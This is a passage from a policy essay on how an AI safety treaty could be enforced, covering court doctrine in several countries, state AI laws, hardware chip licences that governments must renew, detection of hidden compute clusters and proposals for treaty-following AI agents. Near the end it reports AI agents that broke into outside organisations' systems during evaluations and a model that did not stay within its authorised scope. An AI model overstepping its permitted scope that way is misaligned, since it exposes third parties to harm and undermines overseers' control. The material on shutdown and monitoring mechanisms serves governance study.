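A rule that the treaty body adopts later is even less likely to bind an American court. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each could still use. An environmental group wanted the court to enforce the decision against the US environmental agency, but the judges held that it was a political commitment rather than law. The conditional AI safety treaty lets the AI safety institutes set its compute threshold, so Congress would have to legislate in advance to make their figure binding in US law.

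Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government interception of their calls lacked standing because they couldn't show that the harm was "certainly impending". A group that feared an AI catastrophe would have the same difficulty, and it would share its fear with everyone else in the country.

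According to a footnote in *Medellín*, courts presume that even self-executing treaties don't let private people sue. Congress can create that right, as it did in the Clean Air Act, but it can't give standing to someone who has suffered no concrete harm.

| Plaintiff | Injury | Right to sue over an AI treaty duty |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen or campaign group that fears a catastrophe | Probably too remote | Only if a statute provides one, and the injury would remain a problem |
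| Employee dismissed for reporting a violation | Loss of a job | Needs a statute; California already has one for some AI workers |
| Competitor that obeyed the limit | Lost business, if it can prove the link | Needs a statute |
| Foreign government | Possibly a loss of security | Doubtful unless the treaty or a statute clearly grants it |
| US Justice Department | Need not show a personal injury | Needs a statute or other domestic law that the company has broken |

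Doubt about whether foreign governments can enforce treaties in American courts goes back to 1998, when Paraguay tried to stop Virginia from executing a Paraguayan citizen. The Supreme Court found that the consular treaty did not clearly give a foreign nation a right to sue in American courts. China would therefore be unlikely to get a California court to enforce a training limit.

A plaintiff who met every requirement could still lose if the law gave the government discretion. One American statute requires the Secretary of Commerce to identify countries that undermine the international whaling treaty, and the United States must then cut their fishing rights. In the 1980s the Secretary declined to name Japan after it promised to stop commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. To make penalties automatic, an AI statute would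 have to remove this discretion explicitly. A President negotiating with China would probably resist that.

### Four other legal systems

An EU court can apply a treaty directly only if its terms are clear and unconditional and the treaty as a whole permits it. The EU's Court of Justice has mostly refused to apply the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) directly. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), Portugal argued that an EU decision on textile trade with India and Pakistan violated those rules. The court answered that the EU's main trading partners did not let their own judges enforce WTO rules, so the EU would lose room to negotiate that its partners kept if European judges enforced them. The same reasoning could apply to an AI treaty that American courts declined to enforce. Roberts similarly relied on the lack of enforcement by foreign courts, so each country's judges could cite the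 others as a reason not to enforce the treaty.

In the United Kingdom, the government makes treaties, but only Parliament can change the law. Breyer cited a 1993 case brought by Lord Rees-Mogg for the rule that treaties there are not self-executing. An AI treaty would need an Act of Parliament to take effect in British law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

Dutch judges have more power to enforce treaties than American judges because, under the Constitution of the Netherlands, treaty provisions that bind everyone override conflicting statutes. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges based this duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights,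 and used climate agreements and scientific reports to work out how much the state had to do. A Dutch group could try the same argument about AI, though it would need comparable scientific agreement on what a safe limit is. Such a case could matter abroad because the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports.

China's constitution doesn't settle what effect treaties have in court. Supreme People's Court rules in force since January 2024 govern how judges apply treaties in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, for example in shipping and aviation. In those fields, a treaty generally prevails over a conflicting Chinese statute. The rules don't cover criminal cases or suits against the government. A 2023 law also forbids applying a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. A Chinese judge would therefore have no obvious basis for stopping a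 training run that violated an AI agreement.

### Why passengers do better than arms inspectors

Courts are more comfortable applying treaties on air travel than treaties on weapons. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), the US Supreme Court upheld an award to the family of a man with asthma who died on an international flight after a crew member repeatedly refused to move him away from the smoking section. A 1929 treaty made airlines liable for accidents on board, and the Court had only to decide whether the refusal counted as one. The family had suffered an obvious loss that money could compensate, and the President had no reason to object to the result.

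Arbitration treaties are also backed by detailed statutes. Congress has directed federal courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards under a UN convention. Under another treaty, which covers disputes between investors and governments, Congress has given awards the same force as a final judgment of a U.S. state court. The U.S. Supreme Court used both examples to show that Congress knows how to give international decisions domestic effect when it wants to. Businesses in every major economy want awards enforced abroad, so their governments have a steady interest in enforcing them at home.

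A dispute over a training limit would have none of these features. The best evidence might be a satellite image or an intercepted message that the government refused to show in court. The remedy would be an order to stop a project that officials considered vital to national security, perhaps during talks with a rival. If the judge was wrong, a later payment couldn't restore the country's position. Even the unusually bold Dutch courts hesitate here. In 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the government should make the assessment and told it to review the export licence.

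Some claims under an AI agreement would resemble those in airline cases. A company might seek compensation because an inspector leaked its trade secrets, or an engineer might seek lost wages after being fired for whistleblowing. Drafters could put these rights in a separate chapter, state that the chapter is self-executing, and leave enforcement of the training limit to regulators.

### State laws and the missing federal one

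Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay published after the September summit, that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills to change this, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House Accord does not require reports to regulators either. The government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

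Federal officials have strong powers over exports, so they could carry out a chip clause without new legislation. Their authority to require reports is less certain. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to demand reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. No federal statute clearly lets an agency license frontier training, send foreign inspectors into a data centre or halt a run because it exceeds a limit.

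States have filled part of the gap.

| State | What its law requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation; some employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
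| Illinois, since January 2026 | Employers must not use AI that discriminates against workers, and must tell them when they use it for decisions such as hiring | The state's human rights agency and, after a complaint, the worker |

The California and New York laws could support a treaty duty to report incidents. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, which could then share them through the planned incident channel with China. But the federal government can't make the state do this work, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme. The laws also don't limit how large a model a company may train. Their penalties are small relative to the size of the companies they cover, and far below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act.

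Illinois offers a better example of what private plaintiffs can achieve. Its 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets individuals claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case over face recognition. A right like this would suit duties that protect identifiable people, such as a ban on secret AI decisions about welfare or jobs. It would be much less useful against a training run that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

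The state laws are also vulnerable. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A President could also use an international agreement against them. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Nazi-era insurance policies because it conflicted with the President's agreements with European governments. A US deal with China that called for light regulation might therefore weaken the domestic rules that its incident reports depended on. The outcome would be uncertain, though, because the Court in *Medellín* described the President's power in such cases as narrow.

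### Three ways to join, and to leave

The United States joins most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. In a congressional-executive agreement, majorities in both houses of Congress authorise or approve the agreement by statute, as they did for the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. In a sole executive agreement, the President commits the country alone. All three can be binding under international law, but their effects in US law differ.

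| | Senate treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Sole executive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two-thirds of the senators present | Majorities in both houses | The President |
| Force in US courts | Direct only if self-executing | The statute can include rules for companies | Little, unless it rests on an existing statute or the President's own powers |
| Who can end it | In practice the President | Probably the President, though lawyers disagree | The President |
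| What remains afterwards | Any implementing legislation | The statute, until Congress repeals it | Regulations, which the next administration can rewrite |

A Senate treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to join, but it is not much harder to leave than other agreements. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979. Bush left the consular protocol by letter, though the Senate had approved it. Congress can try to prevent this. In 2023 it barred any President from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress, but nobody has tested the law. The lightest form, an agreement the President joins without a vote in Congress, can be unstable. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump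 left again.

For frontier AI, the statute matters more than what the agreement is called. If Congress banned training AI models above a limit, the ban would still bind American companies after a President withdrew from the treaty, unless Congress had made the ban depend on the treaty. Congress could also repeal the ban while the treaty remained in force, because American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty. The other parties to the treaty would then have a valid complaint, but American courts could not act on it.

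An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so a statute is only slightly easier to pass there than a treaty, and it must also pass the House. A President might prefer to begin with an executive agreement on incident reports and chips, where he already has some authority, and leave the training limit for later. Such an agreement would be quick, but the other parties would have to assume that it might last only until the next inauguration.

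Stevens suggested in a footnote to his *Medellín* opinion that Congress could make international judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which the political branches could step in. Congress already requires a 120-day wait before some fishing agreements take effect. A statute could give an AI treaty body's finding legal force after three days unless Congress and the President enacted a law against it. Enforcement would then be the default, as it was under snapback. The President might object that this exposed American companies to decisions by foreigners, and the courts might agree that Congress can't delegate so much power.

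### Regulators under the party

The Chinese government does not need a two-thirds vote to impose a treaty duty on a company. Lee and Hedlin describe an extensive system of rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recently added safety tests and safeguards against loss of control to that system. Officials from the agency and the state planning commission have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

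China divides responsibility among these two bodies, the industry and science ministries, and others. It has no central AI safety agency with a clear mandate. Many of the top technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its records. Lee and Hedlin would give each agency a defined part of the work and have technical bodies design and check the tests. This would help with incident reports, where the main problem is competence.

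Domestic law would not make any of China's agencies independent. The Communist Party controls senior appointments and sets regulators' priorities, so an official who found that a favoured laboratory had exceeded a treaty limit could act only if the leadership wanted him to. Local governments are another obstacle, because their officials gain from investment and prestige. When Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, authorities in some industrial areas under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors. Enforcement improved after the central government sent inspectors who bypassed the local authorities.

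The same dependence can make Chinese enforcement very fast. In November 2020 regulators halted the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group two days before it was due. It would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba, which he had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Few Western regulators could have moved so quickly against such a prominent group. Chinese enforcement of an AI treaty would therefore depend on what the leadership wants, which foreign governments would have trouble finding out.

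Outside inspection could partly make up for this. International nuclear inspectors work in China alongside agencies that are no more independent than its internet regulator. But as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China decides which civilian plants it offers for inspection. Under an AI agreement with the same terms, inspectors could check whether the declared data centres followed the rules but would learn nothing about the others.

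### Punishing a national champion

Neither system offers much protection if a government decides that its own developer should break the limit. An American President could decline to prosecute, and a court would be unlikely to force him to. In China, the government would not order the regulator to enforce the limit. American agencies also have limited independence, since the President can fire the heads of most departments, including Justice and Commerce.

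Governments do sometimes punish important companies that break the rules without official approval. In 2007 ITT, the leading supplier of night-vision equipment to the US Army, pleaded guilty to illegally sending sensitive technology abroad, including to China. It agreed to pay $100 million, but the government let it spend half of this on developing better night-vision equipment and kept buying from it. Officials designed the penalty so that the army would not lose its supplier. A frontier developer could expect similar treatment, perhaps a large fine and stricter supervision while it kept its model.

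Foreign pressure can push a reluctant government to act. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale broke the export rules of a Western group that had no treaty. Japan did little until the United States complained, but then prosecuted the company and two employees and barred the company from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. The employees received suspended sentences, and the court fined the company only 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time. Congress thought this too mild and closed the American market to the company for three years.

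Japan depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade, so it had good reason to listen to American demands. A smaller member that needed American chips would be in a similar position under an AI agreement. The United States and China don't depend on any ally that much, so each would be prosecuting its best developer mainly to satisfy the other.

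## Compliance built into chips and AI agents

Since governments may choose not to punish a breach, some engineers and lawyers want to build compliance into the technology. A chip could stop working unless several governments renewed its licence, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) could refuse an instruction that breached a treaty. Such designs are meant to raise s, the chance that a detected breach meets a response in the earlier condition for violators, and to stop the violation before the violator benefits.

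### A licence that several states must renew

The fullest design comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), part of a study that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, through which all the chip's data would pass. The guarantee processor could report on the chip's work or block it. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

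Licences would rely on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Combined with James Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), the design would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores in each device the information it needs to recognise the approving governments' signatures.
2. The governments sign a licence for that particular chip, with an expiry date or a maximum amount of computation.
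3. The owner installs the licence, and the device checks the signatures and starts a clock or meter.
4. Before the licence runs out, the owner asks for another, and each government decides whether to sign.
5. If too few sign, the chip shuts down or falls back to a short list of permitted tasks.

Governments could stop a cluster just by withholding their signatures. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to shut one down remotely, because an order to stop has to reach the chip through its owner, who could block it.

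The number of signatures required determines who can stop whom. Suppose the United States, China and the EU each hold a key.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop a cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Three | Each can keep its own clusters running |
| Two of three | Two | Any two can stop the third |
| All three | One | Each can stop the other two |

If a licence needs signatures from k of n states, a cluster stops only when at least n − k + 1 of them refuse to sign. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, each could license itself if one signature were enough, and each could shut down the other's clusters if both were required. A third key holder would allow a compromise of two signatures out of three, but whenever the two powers disagreed, it would have to choose between them and risk retaliation from the one it sided against.

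### Three months or three days

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests three months as a possible interval between renewals. The nine-day training run described earlier could finish ten times in that period.

A licence could instead cover a fixed amount of computation, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. To keep 10,000 chips below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each licence could allow at most

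10²⁴ ÷ 10,000 = 10²⁰ operations per chip.

At the speed assumed earlier, a chip would use this up in 2.9 days. Chips that only answered customers' questions would need new licences just as often, about 125 times a year. Governments could automate the signatures, but then nobody would review most of the licences.

A limit on training built into the chips would be more precise. Each guarantee processor would record how much computation had gone into a result and send that figure along with the result. The chips could then add up the total for a model and block any step that exceeded the limit, without anyone having to act during the run. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open technical problems with this kind of counting. Enforcement by chips also works only for rules a chip can check. A chip used to find security flaws in software cannot detect whether its user will repair or exploit them,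 so this approach suits a FLOP limit much better than a ban on "dangerous" AI.

### The fear of a foreign off switch

Shared licences would require the United States and China to let each other help decide whether their data centres kept running. Both would also have to let foreign observers into the factories that make the devices, and let experts take samples apart. Experts who examined one device in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. Governments would also have to register older chips that lacked the mechanism. A state with its own chip industry could leave the system by making ordinary chips again, but only gradually.

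Aarne and Petrie take seriously the fear that a government could use licence renewals for blackmail. If every government had to sign each renewal, one could refuse to sign until it won concessions, while everyone's licences moved closer to expiring. Companies and hospitals that relied on AI could lose service, as could research laboratories. The threat would be worst if the government making it had chips that no longer needed a licence.

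The threat of retaliation is only partly reassuring as a safeguard against the abuse of mutual keys. The usual argument for it is that a government that switched off its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Aarne and Petrie compare a mutual veto to a milder form of MAIM, the standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. They don't expect governments to use the veto regularly, but think it would give countries that are behind some bargaining power. However, a shutdown is easier to order than a missile strike, because it is reversible and kills nobody directly. The United States also runs far more AI chips than China, so it would probably lose more from a mutual shutdown, and in a serious crisis China might think that worth losing its own chips.

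A better answer is to limit what a key holder can block by withholding a key. Aarne and Petrie would require every key holder to approve new rules but let a majority extend the existing ones. Small clusters and models already judged safe could keep running without a licence. Governments could also apply the veto only to chips used for AI research, so that a dispute would halt experiments without affecting hospitals. However, a guaranteed minimum level of permitted use would be very hard to build into the first generation of devices.

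Aarne and Petrie themselves think an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable than one whose chips enforced the rules. In their model, a state keeps to the agreement if

V × (1 − d) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning an AI race compared with preserving the present balance, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Losing counts as zero. If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74 percent. If V is 2, w must be below 56 percent.

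Verification keeps w low because the other side can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating. If the chips themselves enforced the rules, a state that escaped them would face a rival whose chips were still locked. But verification again leaves governments to decide whether to respond, which is the weakness that shared licences were supposed to fix.

### Detecting and preventing

A licence works only on chips that contain the mechanism. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the wider problem into three tasks and compares how eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, would handle each one. The table regroups the measures by whether they detect a violation or prevent one.

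| Task | Detection | Prevention | Technical feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep declared data centres within the rules | Inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors, reruns of declared work | Licences, limits in chips, cutting the power | Sufficient, even for small facilities |
| Bring new chips into the system | Production tracking, registers, factory inspections | Export bans, production caps, closing a factory | Sufficient today; factory controls may weaken later |
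| Find hidden facilities | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence | None | Mostly works above about 10,000 H100s; much weaker below |

Koopmanschap and Barten rate only the third task by the size of the facility. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s the equipment is much less distinctive, and at 100 the facility has no distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice if its owner tried to hide it, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

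The cluster in the nine-day run is therefore at the limit of what outsiders could expect to find. Existing stocks of chips make such a cluster harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

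Their confidence in the first two tasks depends partly on drastic last resorts, such as cutting a data centre's power or halting chip production. Either would work technically, but the power switch for a Chinese data centre is in China and the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so people in those places would have to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside political questions, including who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Seven of the eight proposals rely on inspectors, while only three include licences like those described above.

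### What could be ready, and when

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without new hardware, if governments let them in. Most other methods needed years of research. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor sooner, in under two years, and then add it to existing chips.

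*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even if the methods fully succeeded there, that would not show they could catch a nine-day run in time.

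Work published in 2026 has mostly concerned detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world, which would avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes video tours of data centres directed by a remote auditor. It notes that its methods detect violations but cannot enforce compliance alone, and it recommends using export controls to test tools for a later AI agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a source that describes remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

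The closest thing to a large deployment is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

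The Chip Security Act would require a way to show whether someone had diverted an exported chip. Under the March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to choose among options that include on-site audits and signals that reveal a chip's approximate location. That version did not require remote shutdown, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness. An official would therefore decide how much of the technology to use, even if it worked perfectly.

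Nvidia privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet the tracking requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had publicly called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account is plausible, but Nvidia put nothing in writing. Chip tracking by one exporting country now looks fairly close, but no government appears to have tested a licence that several states must renew.

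### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies a similar idea to software. Governments would deploy agents that followed all instructions except those that breached a named treaty. The article focuses on agents that states use for work such as intelligence, logistics and military planning, and leaves private companies' agents for later. Such agents would be better suited to upholding a ban on certain cyberattacks than a limit on training. But if agents did most of the engineering for a training run, they could refuse to work on an illegal one.

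Suppose a treaty forbids attacks on critical infrastructure, and an official tells an AI agent to disable a foreign company that handles a hospital's payroll. The agent has to decide whether payroll counts as critical infrastructure. The article describes two approaches. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, the agent would read the text in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It could consult the drafting history if the meaning stayed unclear. Alternatively, the parties could write special rules of interpretation for agents and set up a tribunal to settle disputes. A tribunal seems necessary under either approach, because American and Chinese agents might read the same clause differently, and each government could influence how its own agents read it.

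Somebody would also have to certify the agents. If national AI safety institutes certified them, rivals would find the results as hard to trust as those institutes' tests of frontier models. A joint body would need access to some of the most secret software either government owned, and would later have to confirm that the government was still using the version it had tested. Guarantee processors might confirm this without revealing the model. Petrie and colleagues think these chips might even confirm that a developer had trained a model to follow a particular set of written principles, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. Certified agents may therefore have to wait for guarantee processors, as shared licences would.

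The article identifies three obstacles to AI agreements in general. Monitoring may be too intrusive, states may not keep promises to share AI's benefits, and governments or their agents may exploit loopholes. Treaty-following agents are supposed to reduce these problems, but they also raise new questions, including whether agents can interpret treaties well enough, which agents a treaty should cover, and who is responsible for their actions. The article proposes attributing an agent's conduct to the state that deployed it, so that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

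Events in 2026 give little reason to rely on such agents soon. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases don't directly test the proposal, because nobody had trained the agents to follow a treaty, and security evaluations invite hacking. But the limits on a single task are usually clearer than a treaty term such as "critical infrastructure", so an agent that oversteps those limits is unlikely to follow a treaty more reliably. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably make the systems of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements after a few years' work, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

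### The decision that remains

Each of these designs removes one decision from the moment of crisis and leaves another with somebody else.

| Design | What happens automatically | What remains to be decided, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chip licence | Chips stop when it expires | Whether to renew it: the governments with keys |
| Training limit in chips | Chips block a run that exceeds it | When to change the limit: the governments that sign updates |
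| Location checks | A signal shows that a chip has moved | Whether to punish the buyer: the exporting government |
| Treaty-following agent | The agent refuses an instruction | Which agents qualify, and what counts as a breach: certifiers and a tribunal |

*Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an independent custodian or a group of representatives. It adds that hardware cannot judge whether someone has caused harm. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one government from abusing its key, but it could also let a violator's ally block the action. *Beyond Training* (2026), which studies controls on models already in use, expects international agreements to coordinate verification and domestic authorities to handle enforcement. Those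 authorities may hesitate to punish a national champion.

Shared licences would still change what happens when governments disagree or do nothing. As with snapback, the penalty would follow unless enough of them acted to prevent it, so a government that kept quiet to avoid a quarrel would help to stop the cluster. However, officials might soon start renewing licences automatically, because a lapse would disrupt ordinary business. Withholding a signature would then become a deliberate and hostile act again. An agreement could guard against this by forbidding renewal for a large cluster until inspectors had reported on it.
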